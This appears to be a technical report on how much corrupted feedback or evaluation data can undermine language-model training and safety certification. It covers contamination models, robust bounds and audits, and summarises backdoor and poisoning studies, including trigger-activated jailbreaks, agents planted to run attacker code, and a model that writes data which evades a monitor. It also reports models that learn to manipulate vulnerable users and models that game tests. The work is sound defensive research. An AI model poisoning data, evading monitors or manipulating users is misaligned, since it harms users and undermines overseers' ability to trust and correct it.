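# Safety guarantees when part of the evaluation or feedback data is compromised

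## Feedback pipelines, contamination models and kinds of guarantee

Companies that build language models depend on feedback from people and from other models to train a system and to decide whether it is safe to release. Some of that feedback may be false because a rater took a bribe, an intruder hijacked an account, or a grading model repeated the same error thousands of times. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of what can still be proved when a limited share of the data is false.

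In this report, a record is one item of feedback (a label, a score or a comparison). A rater is a person who supplies records, and a judge is a language model that supplies them. The corrupted fraction, ε, is the largest share of records (or of raters, where stated) that an adversary is assumed to control. The corruption budget, k, is the same limit expressed as a count.

### One pipeline and its weak points

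*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) documents a complete example. Raters read a prompt with two responses and recorded which they preferred and how strongly. For each task, the developers kept the three most similar annotations, averaged them and rounded the result. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a public benchmark. A safety test would add a stage in which raters or judges label each of the finished model's answers safe or unsafe.

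An adversary can enter this pipeline at several points:

1. Whoever supplies the prompts and responses decides what the raters compare.
2. A dishonest rater, or someone using a rater's account, can report a false preference.
3. The vendor that recruits the raters and delivers the data can alter whole batches.
4. Where a product collects preferences from its users, anyone with an account can submit them.
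5. Raters and judges can mislabel the finished model's answers in the safety test.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but only two companies managed them. One handled the general, science and code portions and the other handled the multilingual portion, so an intruder at the second company could reach every multilingual record.

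### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred. To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response A a hidden score r(A) and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

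A reward model is a language model refitted to output such a score. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss is highly sensitive to false records. Suppose the reward model already correctly ranks A three points above B. An honest record that agrees produces a gradient of magnitude 0.05 on the score difference, while a label flip, which reverses the recorded preference, produces a gradient of magnitude 0.95 in the opposite direction. The false record therefore has about twenty times the effect of an honest one on this pair.

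Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best model under the RLHF objective implies its own reward: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the language model itself:

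−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

A false record therefore acts on the language model directly, and the developer has no intermediate reward model to test first.

Language-model judges can replace raters at either end of the pipeline. The developer gives the model instructions, a prompt and two answers, and asks for a verdict. Lambert notes that teams often set the judge's sampling temperature to zero to make its ratings less variable. This does not correct consistent errors.

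### What the adversary may change

A guarantee holds only against the kind of corruption that its proof assumes, and the mildest assumption is random noise: each preference label flips independently with a known probability q. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected DPO loss for this case,

((1 − q) × loss on the pair as recorded − q × loss on the pair reversed) / (1 − 2q).

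This corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean data. With q = 0.2 the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and at q = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero. The correction depends on the flips being spread evenly across the data. An adversary allowed to flip 5% of the labels can flip every label on a topic that makes up 5% of the data, and the correction does not fix those labels.

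The adversarial models differ in what the adversary may do to the records and what it knows. In Huber contamination, the data comes from a mixture (1 − ε)D + εQ, where D is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary can only add records, and it chooses Q without seeing the honest ones. Strong contamination, as defined in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), lets the adversary inspect the whole clean dataset, remove up to a share ε of it and replace the removed records with arbitrary ones. Total-variation contamination falls between the two in strength. The adversary may both add and remove records, but only by shifting the distribution by at most ε, without seeing the data.

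This choice matters a lot, for example, in a safety test of 1,000 answers where 3% are unsafe and an adversary with ε = 3% wants the model to look safe.

| Contamination model | What happens to the records | Share recorded as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each label flips with probability 3% | 5.8% |
| Huber | 3% of records come from a source the adversary chose in advance | 2.9% |
| Added records, data seen | The adversary reads 970 honest records, then adds 30 | 2.9% |
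| Total variation | The adversary shifts the distribution by 3%, blind | 0% |
| Removed records, data seen | The adversary deletes the 30 unsafe answers | 0% |
| Label flips only, data seen | The adversary relabels the 30 unsafe answers | 0% |
| Strong contamination | The adversary replaces the 30 unsafe answers | 0% |

An adversary who can only add records barely changes the measured rate, but one who can erase or relabel records hides the problem completely. A developer who tests a model on a fixed set of answers, with labels from outside, should assume that an adversary can at least flip labels. A proof under Huber contamination, which allows only added records, does not protect against this.

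Ordinary quality control can let a single rater remove samples from the training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five annotations per sample and excluded a sample from reward-model training if the three closest annotations differed by more than two points. When a sample has only three annotations, one rater can get it excluded by giving an extreme answer.

Authors use the names of contamination models inconsistently, so the definition needs checking each time. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) calls its assumption Huber contamination. But the attacker it describes inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a fraction ε of it, which is strong contamination, so the paper's results are stronger than the label suggests.

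### Shares of records and shares of raters

A 5% corrupted fraction can mean 5% of the records or 5% of the raters, and these can give an adversary very different amounts of influence. Suppose 10,000 comparisons each receive three records, and the majority decides. An adversary who can pick any 5% of the 30,000 records needs two per comparison and so decides 750 comparisons, or 7.5%. If the adversary instead controls 5% of the raters and the developer assigns raters at random, two or more of them are assigned to the same comparison only about 0.7% of the time, so random assignment reduces the damage about tenfold.

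The advantage disappears if raters choose their own tasks or work at very different rates. If five out of 100 raters supply half of the records, whoever controls those five raters controls half of the records.

Experiments often measure contamination by the number of corrupted raters. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports a test that randomized all the labels from up to half of the annotators, or flipped them if they were binary. Every method of combining labels coped with a few such annotators, and methods that estimate each annotator's reliability improved relative to simple majority vote as the number rose. The result is encouraging about careless raters but provides little evidence about hostile ones, who can answer honestly most of the time and agree with one another on the few items they care about.

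### Does it matter what the adversary has seen?

Strong contamination assumes that the adversary has read the entire clean dataset, which may seem too pessimistic for a rater who sees one task at a time. Such an adversary is called adaptive, while an oblivious adversary must choose its corruptions before seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that works on n records despite an oblivious adversary can be adapted to handle an adaptive one by collecting more data. The adaptive adversary corrupts a larger set of m records, and the algorithm runs on n of them drawn at random. For any test of the output, the adaptive adversary's best chance of producing a given result is then within a chosen margin δ of the oblivious adversary's best chance against the original algorithm.

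The theorem has three conditions. First, the two adversaries must have the same powers, so the theorem equates strong contamination with total-variation contamination, and Huber contamination with its adaptive version, but never strong contamination with Huber contamination. In the table, seeing the data made no difference to the adversary who adds records, and all of the difference came from permission to erase them. Second, the clean records must be independent draws from one distribution over a finite set of values, though the analyst can round the values to make the set finite. Third, m must be larger than n. The proof needs m of order n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴, where d is the number of values the adversary can turn a given record into. If the adversary flips binary labels, d is only 2, but with n = 1,000 the factor n⁴ is already a trillion.

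No feedback budget is large enough for that. Blanc and Valiant also showed that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. For the simple task of estimating how many distinct values a distribution covers, the analyst must roughly square the sample size to handle the adaptive adversary. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since Lambert describes preference data arriving in weekly batches over a contract, with the early weeks spent on calibration. The theorem is a good reason not to worry much about which adversary a theorist picked, but for a real dataset of fixed size, the safe course is to use a guarantee proved directly under strong contamination.

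### Breakdown point and bias floor

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in 1983. The average has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one corrupted value among n can move it arbitrarily far, while the median has a breakdown point of about 1/2. For both, adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. No estimate with this property can have a higher breakdown point than the median, because once half of the values are corrupted, there is no way to tell which half is honest.

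This measure is too coarse for most feedback data, because scores from 1 to 5 cannot move an average to infinity. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) replaces it with the smallest corrupted fraction that causes a given deviation and the largest deviation that m corrupted records can cause. For the average of 1,000 scores between 1 and 5, each changed record moves the result by at most 0.004. Fifty changed records can therefore move it by up to 0.2, and a shift of half a point takes at least 125, or 12.5% of the records.

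Some error remains below the breakdown point, and the part that more data of the same kind cannot remove is called the bias floor. Diakonikolas and Kane show that even for a bell-shaped distribution under Huber contamination, every estimate of the mean has an error of at least the order of ε, however large the sample. If the adversary is stronger and we assume only that the variance is bounded, the floor rises to the order of √ε. At ε = 1%, the two floors are 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations, before constants.

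The constants matter in practice. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) gives an explicit bound for the median of bell-shaped data under Huber contamination. With 95% probability, the error is at most 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) standard deviations, where n is the number of records and ε is the contamination rate, provided both terms are small. With ε = 5%, the bound is 0.16 standard deviations for 10,000 records and still 0.13 for unlimited records.

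### Four kinds of guarantee

Some results, like the one for the median, bound the estimation error. These suit a safety test in which the developer wants to estimate a number, such as a failure rate. They show whether a system meets a safety limit only if the error bound is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. For example, if the estimated failure rate is 2% and the error is at most 2 points, the true rate could be as high as 4%, so the system meets a limit of 5% but might not meet one of 3%.

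Others bound the loss of policy quality, where a policy is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing responses. Mandal and colleagues measure this loss as the gap between the expected reward of a target policy and that of the policy learned from corrupted comparisons. This is closer to what a developer cares about in training, but the proof needs more assumptions, namely that rewards follow a simple linear formula and that the comparisons cover the relevant behavior well enough. Neither is easy to check for a language model.

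A certificate of an unchanged output proves that, for one particular input, no corruption of up to k records would have changed what the system returns. It needs no assumption about how the honest data arose, but it does not show that the output is correct, since a wrong answer can also be stable. The last kind of guarantee is an unchanged ranking, which means that the model at the top of a leaderboard would still be there after any k votes changed. This also concerns only stability, and it will often fail in close races at a very small k.

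### The assumed fraction

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumed value of ε or k that we cannot confirm from the records. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) demonstrate this in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*. Suppose 10% of the labels in a safety test are "unsafe". The true rate may be 10% with every label genuine, or zero with 10% of the labels planted. Both cases produce the same data at any sample size, so an interval that is valid in both must stretch from 0 to 10%, no matter how many labels are collected.

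A developer can often compute a good estimate without knowing ε, for example by taking the median, but cannot then say how good the estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) makes the same point for problems with many parameters: an error bound that contains an unknown ε does not yield a valid confidence set. Luo and Gao showed that, for normally distributed data, if the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the width of the best valid interval shrinks like 1/√(log n) instead of 1/√n, even if the data is perfectly clean. Halving the width then means going from 10,000 records to about 10^16.

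Cho and colleagues show that under Huber contamination, if all n labels are "safe", the true failure rate must be close to zero for any ε below one half. For 1,000 labels, their 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.5%. This holds only because a Huber adversary cannot erase honest records. Under strong contamination, an adversary who controls 3% of the records can make every label "safe" for a model that fails 3% of the time. The value of ε therefore has to come from outside the records, for instance from a limit on how many records one account can submit, or from a trusted set, a small collection that the developer has checked and assumes correct.

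## How little corrupted feedback it takes to change a model

Researchers have deliberately corrupted the training data of language models to see how much corruption it takes to change the models' behavior. These experiments indicate what share or number of records an adversary would need to control, but not what share an adversary actually controls in a developer's data. Most of them plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

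### Poisoned comparisons in RLHF

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest rater who wants a secret word to switch off a model's safety training. They took about 42,500 published comparisons in which raters had chosen the less harmful of two responses, added the secret word to some of the prompts, and flipped the labels on those pairs. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

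Without poisoning, the 7B reward model scored the safe response above the harmful one in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, that figure fell to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. For the 13B model it fell from 76% to 45%. With 5% of the data poisoned, or about 2,130 comparisons, both models fell to 28–29%, and further poisoning had little additional effect.

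Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the attack. On prompts without the trigger, the 7B model with 212 poisoned comparisons scored 74.5%, slightly higher than before. A developer who does not know the trigger has no reason to put it in the test set. Even if it appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 test prompts, failing on all of them would lower a reward model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

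Corrupting the reward model was easier than corrupting the language model trained with it. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it took poisoning about 5% of the comparisons to produce the backdoor, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. Poisoning 3% (about 1,280 comparisons) was enough if training made two passes over the data or if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among raters. The attacker also has less control at this stage because the reward model, not the rater, scores the responses.

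The experiment assumed that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages and does not check for adversarial labels, so a careful developer might be harder to attack. But the attacker was also limited, because the responses came from an old dataset rather than the model under attack.

Rando and Tramèr inferred that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, because two training passes over data that was 3% poisoned had a weaker effect than one pass at 5%. This is weak evidence, since the second pass only repeated the same comparisons. A proper test would hold the number of poisoned records fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

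### The same 250 documents at every model size

The largest test of this kind concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken mostly from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of the model's size or the amount of text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

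The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoned share was therefore about twenty times smaller for the larger model, but this had no noticeable effect on the attack's success.

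Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training on example conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning is closer to a feedback pipeline than pretraining is, since developers often buy example conversations from contractors.

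The pretraining result is limited because the backdoors did not survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since produced a backdoor that does, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

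With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's files, the 4B agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the smallest. The 4B result implies an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. A rare string that the attacker has to plant in the agent's input worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the 4B model. The attack still sometimes worked on the 4B model when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

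### One user's votes

A member of the public may find it easier to vote on a chatbot's answers than to place documents in a training set. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the responses but cannot write them. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for that statement. The developer later trains on the votes with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs.

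In one test, 200 of 2,000 records (10%) promoted an invented animal. A 7B model had chosen the false description on 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and it did so on 51% to 65% afterward, depending on the form of the attack. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned records to 10,000 clean ones (1%) raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records. If each clean record had come from a different person, a single attacker would have been 0.01% of the users but supplied 1% of the votes.

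The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model still produced insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tests, but the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 records were poisoned. With DPO, the rates were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effect with DPO comparable to that with KTO, but it is several times smaller.

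Harmful feedback can also come from ordinary users rather than attackers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8B model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when just 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and gave harmful advice only to them. Real users may leave fewer clues, but the result is a reason not to assume that honest ratings from the other 98% will outweigh the bad ones.

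### Poisoning several stages

Developers often test one training stage at a time, which can miss attacks that span several. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs of four models with 1.7B to 8B parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a clean round of DPO or PPO reduced its success rate to almost zero. Most developers would conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor.

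The later training had only suppressed the backdoor. On the 1.7B model, poisoning only the DPO pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. With PPO, corrupting the preference data had almost no effect by itself, even at 5%, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage. This may help explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack succeeded at 5%. They also included the poisoned data in fine-tuning, although they report that the attack works without this.

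These percentages correspond to small numbers of records. The fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% of the refusal examples is about 23, or 0.09% of the whole set. The preference pairs came from the same collection that Rando and Tramèr used, so 1% is about 425 pairs. The successful combination therefore needed about 448 records, compared with about 638 for the DPO-only attack. Sanderson and colleagues also report that a "greater total budget" of 2% of the refusal examples and 0.5% of the preference pairs reached only 60.8%, but that budget was actually smaller in records, at about 303.

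The stages reinforce each other only if the attacks share a trigger. When two adversaries used different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect, and the later one dominated when both appeared.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with verifiable rewards, a kind of reinforcement learning, has no preference labels to corrupt. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favors the answers that did better than the rest of the group. This prevents a dishonest rater from corrupting the feedback, provided the developer controls the rule and the computers that generate the answers. However, it works only for tasks whose answers a rule can check, such as mathematics and some programming, and not for judgments about tone or harm. It also does not remove what the model learned earlier. Hu and colleagues'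 4B agent had a success rate of 91.3% before a clean round of GRPO and 92.7% after it.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user with one particular name. An 8B model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by the model without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others. The added lists had reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to 4.8%.

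Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German and mostly attributes it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In a simple regression model of this process, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

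where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones. If only 100 examples are poisoned, L is 6% even with the clean data. As clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

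The experiments also showed that changing a model takes a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, the 8B model needed about 500 poisoned ones, or 0.5%. Poisoned examples can cause harmful behavior as well as change harmless traits such as language. In a set of 970 examples, 194 (20%) showed a model gaming its tests under an instruction that invited it to. Under that instruction, 15.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful, compared with 6.7% when all the examples were poisoned.

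Clarke and colleagues mostly used small open models and purpose-built data, and unrelated clean data usually strengthened the effect little or not at all. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Reading the records may not help either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but made a small research model misaligned, though Claude needed many attempts and could practice against the monitor.

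### Fixed counts and fixed percentages

| Experiment | Model size | Corrupted data | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 7B, 13B | 212 comparisons | 0.5% | Prefers the harmful response in over half of triggered pairs |
| Rando and Tramèr, after PPO | 7B, 13B | about 2,130 comparisons | 5% | Backdoor survives |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 250 documents | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
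| Hu and colleagues | 4B | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Malicious command on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |
| Hillel and colleagues | 7B | 100 votes | 1% | False headline chosen 73% of the time |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 1.7B | about 23 examples and 425 pairs | 0.09% and 1% | Backdoor works 100% of the time |
| Clarke and colleagues | 8B | 5,000 examples | 4.8% | German answers to 72% of triggered prompts |

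None of these experiments corrupted the feedback of a system in public use. The largest model of known size had 13B parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models probably have. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a commercial model, but Souly and colleagues poisoned only their own fine-tuned copies of it. Commercial developers may filter votes or limit how many they use from each account, and Hillel and colleagues could not test these safeguards.

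The evidence that the number of corrupted records matters more than their share of the data is good for pretraining and fine-tuning, thinner for votes, and missing for RLHF with PPO. It covers backdoors and other targeted changes, not a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text at random and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of ε. A fixed number of corrupted records therefore does less of this kind of damage as the dataset grows.

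They also proved that the power should be 2 if the training loss is smooth. Corruption then moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the damage is proportional to ε². Their measured powers were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples. In a simplified model that includes such examples, the power depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one setting of that model, cutting ε a hundredfold reduces the damage about 460-fold when data is plentiful but only 16-fold when it is not.

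Guarantees for a fixed percentage and for a fixed count therefore cover different threats. If an attacker can produce at most 250 false records, a guarantee for ε = 1% covers the attack once the dataset has 25,000 records, and the margin widens as the dataset grows. A guarantee for k = 50 never covers it, whatever the size of the dataset. If the attacker is instead a vendor who supplies 5% of all comparisons, the vendor controls 500 records out of 10,000 but 50,000 out of a million. A guarantee for ε = 5% covers this attacker at every size, while a guarantee for any fixed k eventually fails as the dataset grows.

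A percentage guarantee that only bounds an average can hold even when the model has a backdoor. Corrupting 1% of a set of scores from 1 to 5 moves their mean by at most 0.04 points, which most developers would ignore. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, corrupting the same share made a model choose a false headline most of the time. To rule out a backdoor, a guarantee has to cover the model's behavior on prompts that contain the trigger, and the developer does not know which prompts those are.

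Developers should therefore set both limits based on how records enter the pipeline. The share supplied by the largest vendor is a reasonable starting point for ε. For k, developers can multiply the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly run by the number of records they accept from each account. With a cap of ten votes per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to cast the 100 votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, a modest obstacle unless accounts are hard to create.

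## Certifying a failure rate when some labels are false

The simplest safety claim about a model is an upper bound on its failure rate, p. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 cases at random from those the model will face, and honest raters label every answer safe. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03%, and for n labels the bound is roughly 3/n. Enough honest labels can therefore support a very strict claim, but false labels limit how strict the claim can be, and collecting more labels does not remove that limit.

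### The bias floor for a failure rate

Suppose model A fails on a share p of cases and model B on p + ε. An adversary can make B look like A by relabeling each of B's failures as safe with probability ε/(p + ε), which on average changes a share ε of all the labels. B's labels then follow the same distribution as honest labels for A, so no calculation on the labels can tell the two models apart. More labels only give a more precise estimate of the recorded failure rate they share. The adversary can also relabel safe answers as failures. With ε = 1%, a recorded rate of 2% is therefore consistent with any true rate from 1% to 3%, so every estimate can be wrong by at least one point, a minimum called the bias floor.

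An adversary who can only add labels, as in Huber contamination, creates about half as much uncertainty. Two true failure rates, p_A and p_B, produce the same data if (1 − ε)p_A + ε = (1 − ε)p_B, so they differ by ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 1%, a model that never fails will show a 1% failure rate if all the planted labels are "unsafe", and so will a model that fails 1.01% of the time if they are all "safe". Diakonikolas and Kane prove the minimum error for bell-shaped data in the same way. They take two bell curves whose means differ by about ε and add different noise to each so that the mixtures are identical.

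### Counting the failures that could be hidden

If the labels show x failures and an adversary can falsify at most k labels, the sample contains at most x + k real failures. The developer can therefore compute the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate as if there had been x + k failures. This bound is valid whichever labels the adversary falsifies.

If 10,000 labels record no failures but up to 1% of them may be false (ε = 1%), as many as 100 failures may be hidden. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to about 1.2%. One percentage point of that comes from the possible false labels and can't be reduced by collecting more labels at the same ε. The rest is sampling error. With a million labels and the same ε, the bound is still 1.02%. But if the attacker can falsify only 100 labels in total, a million labels lower the bound to 0.012%.

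A developer can support a strict claim only if very few labels are false. To show that p is below 0.1% with 10,000 labels and no recorded failures, the developer must be sure that at most four labels are false.

### Means and medians

For numeric scores, a more robust estimator, such as the median, can reduce the error from false scores. Suppose 1,000 harm scores on a scale from 0 to 100 follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. An adversary who replaces the lowest 5% with scores of 100 raises the mean by about 4 points but the median by only about 1.3.

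Using the median instead of the mean does not help when estimating a failure rate. The failure rate is the mean of labels that are 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, so falsifying a share ε of them moves it by at most ε. That already matches the floor, the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee. The median of the same labels shows only whether the model fails more than half the time. Even with numeric harm scores, rare failures barely affect the median, so a model that gives dangerous answers to 3% of prompts can have almost the same median score as one that never does.

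### A random trusted audit

Getting below the bias floor requires labels that the adversary cannot alter, because collecting more labels of the same kind does not lower it. If trusted reviewers check 300 random cases and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This is slightly better than the 1.2% bound from 10,000 labels of which 1% may be false, and it requires no assumption about ε.

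For the audit, the developer must draw cases at random from the whole test, and nobody who could alter the answers should know in advance which ones the reviewers will see. The reviewers must also judge the answers themselves instead of looking for obvious errors in the existing labels. If they find one failure among the 300 cases, the bound rises to 1.6%.

Stricter claims require more trusted labels, about 3,000 for a bound of 0.1% and 10,000 for a bound of 0.03%. Letting a judge choose which answers people review can reduce the work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to do this while limiting the share of unsafe answers that escape review. If that share is at most 10% and reviewers find 27 unsafe answers, the test contains at most about 30. The error is then a proportion of the failures rather than of all cases, which makes it much smaller when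 failures are rare. However, the two datasets in the experiments had unsafe rates of 30% and 21%, so they provide little evidence about models that fail once in a thousand cases.

### What random assignment and redundancy buy

Assigning raters at random also makes the error proportional to the failure rate. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest, the honest ones are always right, and the developer randomly draws raters for each case from a large pool. With one rater per case, each failure has a 5% chance of going to a dishonest rater, who can hide it, so the recorded failure rate is on average at least 95% of the true one.

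The table compares four rules for combining raters' labels. The bounds assume 10,000 cases with no recorded failures after trusted reviewers have cleared any false alarms. In the last column, the dishonest raters supply 5% of the records but can choose which cases they rate.

| Rule | Chance that a failure stays hidden | Safe answers that dishonest raters can flag | Bound with random assignment | Bound if raters choose cases |
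|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 5% | 5% | 0.032% | 5.4% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.030% | 7.9% |
| Majority of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.030% | 8.8% |
| Any of three objects | 0.0125% | 14% | 0.030% | 5.4% |

This bound depends mostly on random assignment. If dishonest raters can choose their cases, majority voting makes the bound worse, because they need only two of the three records to decide a case. Raters can choose cases by declining others, so a developer who relies on random assignment should also limit how many cases a rater can skip.

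If any single objection flags a case, a failure can stay hidden only when all three raters are dishonest, but dishonest raters can raise false alarms on about 1,430 of the 10,000 cases. Trusted reviewers can check all of these. If they find no real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, whereas a random audit using the same number of trusted reviews would give 0.21%.

Redundancy helps more when honest raters also make mistakes. If each honest rater independently misses 20% of failures, a randomly chosen rater, who may or may not be honest, misses 24%. A majority vote of three raters then misses 14.5% of failures, while flagging a failure whenever any of the three objects misses only 1.4%. These figures hold only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If every rater overlooks the same kind of failure, adding more raters does not help. This is a particular concern with language-model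 judges, which often make the same errors.

### How often safety judges are wrong

Judges mislabel answers even when nobody tampers with them, and recent strong models disagree with people on about one case in ten. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed with manually checked safety verdicts on 31 of 300 conversations (10.3%). *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, compared two judges with the majority of three human annotators. GPT-5.5 differed from the majority on 9.2% of 997 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8.5% of 973.

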